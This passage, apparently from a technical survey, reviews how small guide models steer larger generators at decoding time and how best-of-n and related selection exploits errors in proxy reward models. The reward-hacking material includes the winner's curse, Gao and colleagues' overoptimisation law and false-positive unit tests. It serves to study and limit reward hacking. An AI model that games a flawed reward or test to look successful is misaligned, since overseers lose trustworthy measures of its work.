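A guide that generates poor answers can thus improve a much stronger model. The Tulu result is especially striking because tuning had raised that model's own win rate only from 9.0 to 9.5 percent. The search depends more on a useful difference between the tuned and untuned models than on the quality of their own answers.

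Much of the search's gain came from choosing among finished answers. With Zephyr as the guide, best-of-4 accounted for 2.2 of the 3.5 points gained by Llama 3 and 3.6 of the 4.1 gained by GPT-3.5. The search's remaining advantage is small for a test of 805 prompts, although it beat best-of-n in all ten combinations of guide and generator that Zhou and colleagues tried. Proxy tuning did little for generators that were already good at following instructions. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 16.2 percent alone, 15.5 with proxy tuning using Zephyr, 16.6 with proxy tuning using Tulu, and about 19 with the search using either guide.

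In smaller experiments, a pair of GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters steered generators with up to 8 billion parameters. The search nearly matched direct fine-tuning on summaries, even though most of the generators already summarised better than the tuned GPT-2. Proxy tuning with a well-chosen strength worked best for making film reviews positive. Zhou and colleagues suggest that changing single words is enough to make a review positive, while improving a summary requires changing longer stretches of text. They left open whether a weak guide can help on tasks with a correct answer.

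*W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the beam search with a Monte Carlo tree search that uses the same kind of score. The search passes the highest value found in each branch back up the tree, rather than the average, as is standard. It also explores more when the generator is uncertain. A pair of 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models steered eight generators with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and two reward models that had not guided the search scored the answers. Tree search raised the average reward for every generator under both reward models.

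The simpler methods were less reliable with this guide. Under one judge, best-of-n lowered the reward of the untuned Llama 3 model from −0.68 to −1.28, and that of the untuned Llama 2 model from −0.75 to −1.22. Chunk-level beam search lowered the reward of an instruction-tuned Tulu 2 model from −0.13 to −0.73. Best-of-n scores only finished answers, so its failures mean that the guide gave higher scores to worse answers. A more thorough search for high scores would not obviously fix that, so tree search's success with the same generators is surprising. One possible reason is that tree search starts its branches from the generator's most likely tokens, which may have kept it away from answers that the guide scored too highly.

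### Letting the small model write the opening

Song and colleagues' experiment with openings suggests that a small tuned model can also guide a generator by writing text, without scoring anything. In their method, weak-to-strong decoding, a model with 3 billion parameters drafts the answer. The large generator takes over at the first point where it assigns the last six tokens of the draft a geometric mean probability of at least 0.8.

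Weak-to-strong decoding raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 score of untuned Llama 3.1 70B from 2.5 to 23.7 percent, compared with 5.7 percent for best-of-n. Mathematics and coding scores did not fall, although preference tuning had made the small model that drafts the opening worse at both. On GSM8K, the generator scored 82.3 percent alone and 82.5 percent with the drafted opening. It usually took over early on mathematics problems, so it produced most of the reasoning.

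On AlpacaEval the generator took over later, and scores rose as Song and colleagues made the switching rule stricter and let the small model write more. Drafts could be up to 512 tokens long, so part of the improvement may come from the small model's own writing. As with proxy tuning, the generator was untuned and the guide had already learned the behaviour that scores well on the test.

### Pairs that get worse

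*To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) examines how reliable weak guides are across many combinations of models. The study began with an existing method called Nudging, in which the decoder uses the guide's most likely next token whenever the generator's most likely token has a probability below 0.4. The guides were instruction-tuned Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the generators were untuned models from the same families with 8 or 9 billion. The study also included fine-tuned versions of the generators, for a total of nine models, and used six benchmarks covering mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and safety.

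Many pairs of guide and generator did worse than the generator alone. With Qwen as both guide and generator, steering failed on every benchmark. Llama and Gemma guides did about equally well with generators from their own family and from other families. Gan and colleagues tested whether vocabulary mismatch could explain the failures and found no significant relation. A guide whose suggestions were usually among the generator's own top 50 tokens could still make the answers worse.

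The effect of steering on Llama 3.1 8B depended heavily on the guide's ability at the task. On 100 GSM8K word problems, the untuned generator solved only 11 percent. It solved 27 percent with a Qwen guide and 59 percent with a Gemma guide, still well below the fine-tuned version's 87 percent. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, steering lowered the generator's score from 58 percent to roughly the guide's own level. The generator scored 48 percent with the Qwen guide and 45 percent with the Gemma guide, while the guides alone scored 48 and 46 percent.

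Results also tended to be worse when the guide supplied more of the tokens, particularly when it supplied over 20 percent. This correlation was statistically significant on three of the six benchmarks. Gan and colleagues propose that both models struggle at the same points, and that a bad suggestion from the guide leaves the generator with a strange prefix, which makes it uncertain again and triggers more suggestions. If so, the guide's errors do coincide with the generator's, at least for some pairs of models.

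The correlation doesn't prove that frequent steering causes the damage, because a poor match between the models could produce both. Gan and colleagues therefore limited the guide to 15 percent of the tokens and rejected all its suggestions beyond that. On GSM8K, the limit lowered the scores of all four pairs they tested, for example from 54 to 46 percent when Qwen guided Gemma. The score fell from 67 to 58 percent even for a pair in which the guide supplied only about 10 percent of the tokens on average, probably because some individual answers went over the limit. The rejected suggestions had therefore been helping on balance. A high rate of intervention is more useful as a sign that two models are a poor match than as something to reduce.

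BlendIn mixes the two models' probabilities at uncertain points instead of using the guide's choice alone. The guide's share of the mixture is its top probability divided by the sum of the two models' top probabilities, plus a small bonus if the guide's choice is also plausible under the generator. If the generator's top token has probability 0.3 and the guide's has 0.9, the guide gets a share of at least 0.75. A guide that is confident but wrong therefore still gets most of the weight, so the method relies on good calibration.

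Gan and colleagues report that BlendIn improves on Nudging by up to 50 percent, but that figure reflects a rise from 10 to 15 correct answers in a sample of 100. On the full test sets, BlendIn left all three GSM8K results unchanged and added at most two points elsewhere, within the margin of error. The small samples could also be very unrepresentative. On the safety benchmark XSTest, Nudging with Qwen guiding Llama scored 3 percent on the sample and 52 percent on the full set.

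### Steering only some tokens

Another way to handle an unreliable guide is to ignore it for part of the answer. In *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) started from an existing guide with only 4 million parameters, which accepts or rejects each token the generator proposes. They found that the guide's uncertainty was close to the maximum on most tokens, in both general and safety tasks.

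Entropy over two options is highest when each has a probability of one half, where it equals ln 2, or 0.693 nats. It changes very little near that point, so a guide that gives acceptance a probability of 0.6 still has 97 percent of the maximum entropy. Many such small preferences can add up over a long answer. High uncertainty also need not mean poor calibration, because most single tokens make little difference to whether an answer is safe, and a well-calibrated guide should have no strong preference about them.

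The method, TUSA, applies the guide only when the product of two numbers is high compared with its recent average. The first number is the guide's confidence, measured as the KL divergence of its two probabilities from an even split. The second is high for rare words and low for common ones such as "the". The guide was active for about 60 percent of tokens on one safety benchmark and 45 percent on a general one.

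Zhu and colleagues compared TUSA with constant steering, which uses the same guide on every token, for five generators and three safety benchmarks. TUSA did better on overall preference, the share of wins minus the share of losses, in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Constant steering did better on harmlessness in nine, including eight of the nine with Mistral generators. With Mistral 7B v0.2 on the BeaverTails benchmark, TUSA led by 28.9 points on helpfulness, trailed by 19.6 on harmlessness and was 4.7 points ahead overall. The overall figure is close to the average of the other two, so a large gain in helpfulness can hide a loss of safety. TUSA would have been the worse choice in that test for someone using the guide to prevent harm. On two general benchmarks, TUSA improved overall preference by about 5 points on average.

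The choice of tokens mattered, since TUSA beat a version that skipped the same number at random by an average of 6 to 12 points of preference, depending on the benchmark. But the guide's confidence explained only part of the benefit. When Zhu and colleagues removed the preference for rare words and relied on confidence alone, the advantage over constant steering was 0 to 4.5 points, compared with 4.5 to 11 for the full method.

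*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* applies the value model only at tokens where the generator is uncertain, meaning that the entropy of its next-token probabilities is above a threshold, typically about 1 nat. This worked better than choosing tokens at random, by position or by attention patterns. The best results usually came from steering between 20 and 80 percent of tokens. Raising the guidance strength sometimes made answers much worse when steering every token, but sparse steering could use high strengths safely.

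This seems to conflict with Gan and colleagues' finding that guides often fail where the generator is uncertain. But nudging replaces the generator's token with the guide's, while sparse junction steering only reweights the generator's top candidates, so the guide cannot introduce a token to which the generator assigns very low probability. The sparse junction steering tests also used stronger guides. In the main tests, the value model was as large as the generator. The tests with smaller guides paired a 4-billion-parameter value model with generators of 8 and 14 billion parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter value model with an 8-billion-parameter generator. These smaller guides still worked well, often with an even lower share of steered tokens.

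The generator also limits what sparse steering can achieve, because the guide only reweights the generator's candidates. Untuned Qwen3 models often matched their officially tuned versions when the guide steered 20 to 40 percent of tokens. Untuned Llama 3 models matched theirs on safety but fell short on helpfulness and honesty, which the paper attributes to the generators' lack of fluency.

### Which gaps researchers have tested

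The size gap alone is a poor measure of how weak a guide is. The table lists the main tests by model size and shows how well the guide and the generator each do the task.

| Test | Guide | Generator | Size ratio | Ability at the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 7B pair | 70B, untuned | 10 | Guide better |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.5B | 32B | 21 | Only the guide had training in long reasoning |
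| Song and colleagues | 3B | 70B, untuned | 23 | Only the guide had preference tuning |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7B pairs | 70B, tuned | 10 | Guide much worse |
| Zhou and colleagues, summaries | 0.124B pair | up to 8B | up to 65 | Guide mostly worse |
| Ding and colleagues | 1B pair | 7B to 8B | 7 to 8 | Mixed |
| Gan and colleagues | 1B to 1.7B | 8B to 9B, untuned | 5 to 9 | Guide mostly better |
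| Zhu and colleagues | 0.004B | 3B to 8B | about 800 to 2,000 | Guide cannot write answers |

The ratio of 2,000 overstates the gap between the two models. Zhu and colleagues' guide takes the generator's internal state as its input, so the large model has already done most of the processing of the text. Among guides that take the text itself as input, the largest ratio is about 65, for summarization.

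Researchers have tested gaps in knowledge less than gaps in size. When a guide clearly worse than the generator still helped, the goal was an answer that people or a reward model would prefer. Such a guide can improve tone, format or helpfulness without having more knowledge than the generator. When Gan and colleagues used guides with less knowledge of common misconceptions than Llama, the guides made Llama's answers less accurate. Calibration has had the least direct testing, because TUSA and BlendIn measure how confident a guide is, and a confident guide can be wrong.

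None of these tests used a current frontier reasoning model as the generator. The largest generators of known size have 70 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier. For long reasoning, the closest evidence comes from Value-Guided Search, where a 1.5-billion-parameter guide helped a 14-billion-parameter generator much less than it helped a generator its own size.

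## How selecting for high scores exploits errors in the guide

A guide that scores the generator's ordinary answers accurately can still be badly wrong about the answers that a search returns. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the guide overrates it, and selecting by score favours both kinds. Drawing more candidates makes the search more likely to find both good answers and overrated ones.

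### Why the top score is usually too high

Economists who study auctions call this effect the winner's curse. If twenty companies estimate the value of an oil field, the highest estimate is probably too high, even when the estimates are right on average. Khalaf and colleagues apply the term to best-of-n, where the highest-scoring candidate takes the place of the highest bid.

Suppose that true reward and the guide's error are independent, that each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the guide's score is their sum. The answer that best-of-16 returns has an average score of 2.50, of which 1.25 is true reward and 1.25 is error. With 1,000 draws, the average score rises to 4.58, and half of it is still error. With a perfect guide, the average true reward would be 1.77 for 16 draws and 3.24 for 1,000.

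In this example the guide wastes half of the selection effort, but more draws never do harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If true reward and error are independent and normal, each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, this much true reward:

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error))

The fraction is always positive, so true reward keeps rising with the score. True reward can fall only if the error is of a different kind, such as one that is larger among the highest scores. In an example from Dandapanthula and colleagues, 1 percent of the generator's answers are bad and the guide rates them above all others. Best-of-4 then returns a bad answer 4 percent of the time, best-of-69 half of the time and best-of-300 95 percent of the time.

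Gao and colleagues use answer length to show how such errors can arise. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Selecting for high scores then favours answers longer than any in that data, even though the extra length may no longer help. Gao and colleagues thought that errors like this, outside the range of the training data, caused most of the falls they measured.

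### The overoptimisation law for best-of-n

Measuring the effect takes so many judgements of true quality that collecting them from people would be far too expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90 percent of the comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters generated answers, and best-of-n selected among them by proxy score. The gold model's score for the selected answers served as their true reward.

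The gain in true reward over the unguided generator fitted a simple formula:

gain = d(α − βd), with d = √KL

The gain is measured in standard deviations of the gold score. α and β are fitted coefficients, and this β is unrelated to the inverse of the guidance strength. Because Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n, the formula in effect relates true reward to n.

The case where true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 explains the square root. Raising the mean reward by g then requires a KL divergence of at least g²/2 nats, so even a perfect guide cannot gain more than √2 · d. The term αd grows in proportion to that limit, but the loss βd² grows faster and eventually exceeds αd. The gain peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β).

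With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the peak lies at d = 1.67, or about 43 draws:

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Any n from 16 to about 135 gives at least 96 percent of the maximum gain, so stopping at 16 draws would save a lot of computation and lose little of the gain. The gain disappears at about 180,000 draws.

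Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it on draws up to n = 60,000. This makes the fit more convincing than if they had chosen the formula after seeing all the data.

With larger guides, β was smaller, and true reward peaked higher and at a larger divergence. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The best n is very sensitive to β. Halving β from 0.3 to 0.15 doubles the peak gain to 1.67 but quadruples the divergence at the peak, which raises the best n from 43 to about 180,000.

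More preference data also raised true reward and reduced exploitation, but α and β did not follow a clear trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than the one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with. But true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and true reward was also similar. This comparison covers only two sizes.

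The divergence at which true reward peaks depends on how the reward is optimised. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning reached a far higher divergence than best-of-n before true reward peaked, although the two methods looked more alike when plotted against proxy reward. A limit of 2.78 nats that suits best-of-n might therefore be far too strict or too loose for token guidance.

Because the gold model defines true reward, the experiment also leaves out errors that arise when people's judgements do not reflect what they want. The proxies and the gold model were built on the same kind of network, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlations between reward models could make the results differ from those with human judges.

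### How much preference data supports how much selection

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the formula for data that the 2022 study lacked. They consider a guide that learns from M comparisons and a steered system that may diverge from the generator by at most K nats. If true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, then

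gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the probability that any given answer suits a new prompt. It roughly measures how well the preference data carry over between prompts.

The K term in the bound comes from shifting a normal distribution, as before. The other term comes from counting the answers in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and about 2pM of them suit the new prompt. The data contain no information about other answers, so choosing among those gains nothing on average. At best, the guide can identify the highest of about 2pM normal draws, which grows only as the square root of the logarithm of 2pM.

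The ceiling therefore rises slowly with more data. Doubling it requires raising pM to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand relevant comparisons to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues recommend that K grow in proportion to log(pM). Since best-of-n has a divergence of about ln n − 1, n can grow roughly in proportion to the amount of relevant data.

Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and tested best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true reward at any n. With the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. The curve also fitted well when they approximated the tilted distribution instead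 of using best-of-n, and when they randomly reversed a third of the preference labels.

For the smallest proxy, plain log M explained 99.0 percent of the variation, too close to the square-root fit to tell the two apart. The square root fit better for the larger proxies, which were trained on labels without noise. Under either fit, returns diminish steeply as M grows.

The bound is an upper limit, so it does not explain why true reward falls after the peak. The fits cover the peak's height but not its position, so the advice on K rests mainly on the theory. In the experiments, each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the number of prompts grew with M, from 2 to 1,000. Some of the benefit of a larger M may therefore come from more varied prompts, and a developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less.

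### How often the true reward can turn

The fitted law has a single peak, and Khalaf and colleagues asked whether this is inevitable. They write r(u) for the true reward of an answer at proxy rank u, the share of the generator's samples with a lower proxy score. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of that rank by n·uⁿ⁻¹. Increasing n therefore moves probability towards the top of the ranking, so the average true reward depends increasingly on r at high ranks.

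Their theorem states that, for any bounded and non-negative true reward, this average either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. That leaves four possible shapes:

| Shape | What happens as n grows |
|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | True reward keeps rising |
| Reward hacking | True reward rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | True reward falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | True reward falls from the start |

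One of their examples shows the second shape. True reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1. It peaks at about the 92nd percentile of proxy score and falls to zero at the top. The average true reward is 0.19 with one draw, 0.68 with 12 or 13, and 0.27 with 100.

However, the theorem is too general as stated. Suppose that true reward is 1 for ranks between 0.5 and 0.9 and again above 0.99, and 0 everywhere else. The guide then overrates the bad answers ranked between 0.9 and 0.99 but still puts the best answers on top. The average true reward of best-of-n changes direction twice, rising from 0.41 at n = 1 to 0.63 at n = 3, falling to 0.29 at n = 25 and rising again to 0.63 at n = 100.

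A narrower version does hold. For a smooth r, integrating by parts gives the rate at which the average changes with n:

∫₀¹ r′(u) · (−ln u) · uⁿ du

The factor −ln u is never negative, so only r′ can make the integrand change sign. By a standard property of the weights uⁿ, the integral changes sign no more often as n grows than r′ does along the ranking. So if true reward has at most one turning point in proxy rank, best-of-n has at most one as n grows. If true reward rises and then falls along the ranking, best-of-n also improves and then gets worse, unless the fall starts at such a low rank that even a second draw lowers expected true reward.

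Increasing n until true reward first declines finds the best n if true reward has a single peak. If true reward changes direction more than once, this rule may stop too early, and a few tests at small n cannot rule out a later rise.

### Tuning the amount of selection

Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune method finds the best setting from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to ranks and finds the n at which the average true reward stops changing. Adding a draw makes answers above rank e^(−1/n) more likely and those below it less likely. At the best n, the true reward gained from answers above that rank equals the true reward lost from those below it. In the example with the peak at the 92nd percentile, this happens at n ≈ 12.5.

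For soft best-of-n, HedgeTune keeps n fixed and adjusts the guidance strength λ until the covariance between the candidates' true reward and proxy rank, computed under the selection probabilities, averages zero. If the average is positive, stronger selection would still help.

Best-of-Poisson, the variant that draws one answer plus a Poisson number of extra ones, gives finer control than an integer n because the average number of draws can be fractional, such as 1.5 or 12.3. If μ is the average number of extra draws, the chance that every candidate ranks below u is u·e^(−μ(1−u)). The result is so close to the tilted distribution that the best μ also indicates how strongly one could safely tilt. True reward still falls if μ is too high, so Best-of-Poisson does not prevent exploitation by itself.

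Khalaf and colleagues tested these methods in two settings. In the artificial one, a 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They treated a reward model's scores as the true reward and made a proxy by reversing the order of the best summaries. They then measured how often the chosen summary beat a random one by at least 10 percent in true reward. Even when they reversed only the top 5 percent, soft best-of-n with the best λ did about 10 percent better on this measure than plain best-of-n from around 50 draws onwards.

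The more realistic setting used small proxies, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences from a gold model, to choose among 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Exploitation was stronger with less training data and when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With a well-chosen λ, soft best-of-n reached the same peak true reward as plain best-of-n and then stayed almost level as n grew. Some proxies made the answers worse even with only two answers to choose from, in which case it is best to ignore the guide. Others produced the grokking shape, with true reward rising only at large n.

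Tuning needs true-reward data, which developers use a proxy to avoid collecting. Khalaf and colleagues suggest collecting it once, for example by having a slower and better model judge a sample. The sample must also contain enough answers with very high proxy scores, since results at large n depend almost entirely on them. HedgeTune solves for a point where the average true reward stops changing, so it could return a minimum in a grokking case. Computing the average true reward at every n from the same sample would avoid this. Without any true scores, a developer has to rely on assumptions about the guide's errors and the generator's coverage, as pessimistic selection methods do.

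### When a checker passes wrong answers

Some guides give only a pass or a fail. A program's unit tests are one example, and the natural procedure is to keep drawing programs until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that this cannot remove wrong programs that pass. If an attempt is correct with probability r, every correct program passes, and a wrong one passes with probability f, then the first program to pass is correct with probability

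r / (r + (1 − r)f)

The formula does not include the number of attempts, so more sampling cannot raise the ceiling it gives. This ceiling is lower for weaker generators, because they write more wrong programs for each correct one.

Stroebl and colleagues use a simple model to summarise the results of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. The generator writes a correct program 87 percent of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58 percent of the set, and 13 percent of the time on the remaining hard tasks. A quarter of wrong programs pass the tests. Sampling until a program passes therefore gives an accuracy of at most 96 percent on the easy tasks and 37 percent on the hard ones, or 72 percent overall, compared with 56 percent for a single attempt.

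The experiments used the original HumanEval tests as the guide and a much larger set of hidden tests as the truth, and did the same with a second benchmark, MBPP. Weaker generators produced more false positives, meaning wrong programs that passed the original tests. Several of these generators could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt, even with unlimited attempts. False positives also tended to be harder to read, with worse naming and commenting. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

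This differs from the exploitation that Gao and colleagues measured, because the number of correct programs never falls as attempts increase. But more attempts become harmful when a wrong program is worse than none. Easy tasks usually pass early, so those that remain are mostly hard. In the simple model, hard tasks make up 42 percent of all tasks but 83 percent of those that fail the first attempt. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, a second attempt is worthwhile but a third is not. If it does twice as much harm, the generator should stop after one attempt.

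When the cost was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models. At lower costs, the best number varied widely between generators, and Stroebl and colleagues found no clear reason. People wrote the tests in their study, and a system that has to write its own would probably reject some correct programs too.

Mathematics has a similar problem, because a solution can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, which makes it a false positive. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions line by line. They tested best-of-n and weighted voting with a 72-billion-parameter reward model, and two step-by-step searches guided by a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. With more samples, the shares of right answers and of fully sound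 solutions both generally rose, but the gap between them remained. False positives were more common on harder problems and with general models than on easier problems and with models trained for mathematics.

Sound solutions became more frequent as the search grew, so these results do not show exploitation. They do show that the guides failed to filter out faulty reasoning, and that scoring by the final answer overstates what a search has achieved. The overstatement was larger for the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples, which researchers often use as the upper limit for a perfect guide. The study counted a missing step as a fault, which matters in a proof but less to someone who needs only the number. It did not include models that write long chains of reasoning.

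### Guides that act at every step

Gao and colleagues left GeDi-style steering and beam search for later work, and measurements of exploitation under such methods are still scarce.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) is one of the few papers to test for this exploitation directly. It used ARGS, which steers each token with an ordinary reward model, at strengths (λ) from 0.5 to 2. It found no sign of exploitation at λ = 0.5. At higher strengths, the average reward rose, but the share of answers that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the comparison answers fell below 40 percent. Steering so hard that the text breaks down is a different failure, because it lowers the reward as well.

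Capping each token's score at 2 prevented the exploitation, even at higher strengths. The cap limits how much one overrated token can change the generator's output probabilities. At λ = 2, a score of 2 multiplies a token's probability by e⁴, or about 55, relative to a token with a score of 0. With a cap of 5, the factor could reach e¹⁰, or about 22,000. But a cap also removes real differences between tokens that score above it. The test may overstate the danger for trained value models, because ordinary reward models are less reliable on prefixes.

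In block guidance, the winner's curse depends on block length. In the earlier calculation, the chance of success typically changed by 0.25 per block with four blocks and by 0.016 with 1,024. If the guide's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and are independent between candidates, the formula for normal errors implies that about 86 percent of a candidate's apparent advantage is real with four blocks, but only about 2 percent with 1,024.

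*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) studies this overestimation in beam search and when more search stops helping. It treats Gao and colleagues' best-of-n as the special case of a search one level deep. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that beam search can discard the best answers even when every value is exact, so a decline in quality under a wider beam does not by itself prove exploitation. Distinguishing these two causes requires tests with values known to be correct, or at least a record of proxy and true reward at each search width.

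## What can be guaranteed when the guide is imperfect

A developer who has some true rewards can use them to find the best amount of selection, as HedgeTune does. Without true rewards, any guarantee depends on an assumption about how accurate the guide is. Huang, Block and colleagues (*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, 2025) assume only that the guide is accurate on average over the generator's own answers, and prove how strong a guarantee this assumption allows.

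### Regret, guide error and coverage

The analysis treats one prompt at a time. It compares the steered system with a comparator, which can be any distribution over answers that one would like to match. Regret is the comparator's mean true reward minus the steered system's. The guide's error is its mean squared error on the generator's answers:

ε² = average of (r(x, y) − r*(x, y))² over answers y from π_ref

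Here r is the guide's score and r* is the true reward. The coverage coefficient measures how far the comparator, written μ, departs from what the generator usually writes:

C = average of μ(y) / π_ref(y) over answers y from μ

A large C means poor coverage. If the comparator gives only good answers, in the same relative proportions as the generator, then C = 1/p, where p is the generator's chance of giving a good answer. C is about 2.86 for the toy generator and 100 for a task that a generator solves once in 100 attempts.

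The coefficient C lets us bound the guide's error on the comparator's answers using its error on ordinary answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the guide's average absolute error on the comparator's answers is at most ε√C. For example, if ε = 0.02 and C = 100, the bound is 0.2.

Huang and colleagues prove that a loss of this order is sometimes unavoidable. For any selection method and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a true reward, a guide with mean squared error of at most ε², and a comparator with a coverage coefficient of at most C, for which

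regret ≥ ¼ √(Cε²)

With C = 100 and ε = 0.02, the regret is at least 0.05, or 5 percent of the range if rewards run from 0 to 1. The bound holds for any number of draws, so more computation cannot remove the regret.

Suppose, for example, that the generator's answers fall into 100 equally likely groups and the guide gives every answer the same score. The score is correct for 99 groups and 0.2 too low for the other, so ε² = 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004 and ε = 0.02. A comparator that answers only from the underrated group has C = 100. The scores don't show which group is underrated, and every selection method takes at most 1 percent of its answers from at least one group. If that group is the underrated one, the regret is at least 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198.

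The theorem is a worst-case result. Some guide with the given ε causes this loss, but another with the same ε may cause much less.

### Why best-of-n needs the right n

For best-of-n with rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee that, without constants and logarithmic factors, is

regret ≲ C/n + √(nε²)

The first term reflects the risk that none of the n draws is as good as the comparator's answers. The second term reflects the guide's errors. Best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely as under the generator, so the mean squared error on the returned answers can be up to n times ε².

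For C = 100 and ε = 0.02, the terms are equal at n ≈ 292, where each is about 0.34, while √(Cε²) is 0.2. These figures show only the rough scale because the theorem does not specify the constants. The relative gap widens as the guide improves, since reducing ε tenfold reduces √(Cε²) tenfold but the best-of-n guarantee only 4.6-fold. Huang and colleagues also prove that on some problems no choice of n improves on this slower rate.

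Best-of-n is nearly optimal under a stricter measure of coverage, the largest value of μ(y)/π_ref(y) over all answers. If the reward is simply right or wrong and the comparator is the generator restricted to correct answers, this ratio is 1/p for every correct answer, where p is the generator's probability of answering correctly. The largest ratio then equals the average, and best-of-n is nearly optimal with somewhat more than 1/p draws. In other cases, the largest ratio can be far above the average. For example, a comparator might usually answer like the generator, but 0.1 percent of the time give an answer that the generator writes once in a million attempts. Its average ratio is then about 2, and its largest is about 1,000.

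Too large an n can ruin the result even when ε is small, as a variant of Dandapanthula and colleagues' example shows. Suppose one in 2,500 of the generator's answers is worthless but gets a perfect score of 1 from the guide. The guide scores all other answers correctly, and they are all worth less than 1. Here ε is again 0.02, but best-of-2,500 returns a worthless answer 63 percent of the time.

### InferenceTimePessimism

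The trouble with best-of-n is that a single number sets both how widely it searches and how much it trusts the guide. Huang and colleagues' method, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It replaces the KL penalty with a penalty based on the χ² divergence, and so aims to maximise

λ · (mean score under π) − ½ · average of (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)² over answers y from π_ref

The solution multiplies each answer's probability by a weight

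w(y) = max{0, λ(r(x, y) − c)}

where the cutoff c makes the probabilities sum to one. To sample from this distribution, the method uses rejection sampling:

1. Draw n answers from the generator and score them.
2. Find the cutoff c for which the weights of these answers average 1.
3. Draw further answers one at a time, accepting each with probability w(y)/w_max, where w_max is the weight of an answer with the highest possible reward.
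4. Return the first accepted answer, or one more ordinary draw if n attempts produce none.

The weight grows in proportion to the score, while the tilted distribution's multiplier grows exponentially. With rewards between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed λ + 1. With λ set to 10 for both methods, the weight can make an answer at most 11 times as likely, while tilting can make a very rare answer up to about 22,000 times as likely. In the example with one worthless answer in 2,500, InferenceTimePessimism at this setting returns a worthless answer at most 0.44 percent of the time.

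This limit does not depend on n, because extra draws only bring the output closer to the same target distribution. They can make the result worse if it started above the guaranteed level, but they cannot push it below that level. Tilting has no equivalent guarantee, because on some problems it falls short at every λ. Rejection sampling from the tilted distribution can also take a number of draws that grows as e^λ.

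Without constants, the guarantee for InferenceTimePessimism is

regret ≲ √(Cε²) + C/λ + λε²

λ must be high enough to move the output away from the generator but low enough to limit the effect of the guide's errors. The best choice is λ ≈ √C/ε, which is 500 in the running example, where it makes all three terms 0.2. With this λ, the regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor if n is at least on the order of λ. Users can make n as large as their budget allows, but they still have to tune λ, since they rarely know C or ε and both vary between prompts.

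Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with four generators and four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from a single unguided answer. Each cell gives the figure for InferenceTimePessimism with the best λ, then the figure for best-of-8,192. The reward models run from the smallest, with 1.4 billion parameters, to the largest, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

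| Generator | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | 0.3 / −3.1 | 1.3 / 1.2 | 5.4 / 5.7 | 4.8 / 5.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.2 / −12.1 | 25.4 / 22.5 | 57.3 / 58.3 | 53.2 / 63.7 |
| Llama 3 3B | 5.2 / −4.4 | 14.4 / 11.5 | 27.5 / 27.4 | 29.7 / 30.5 |

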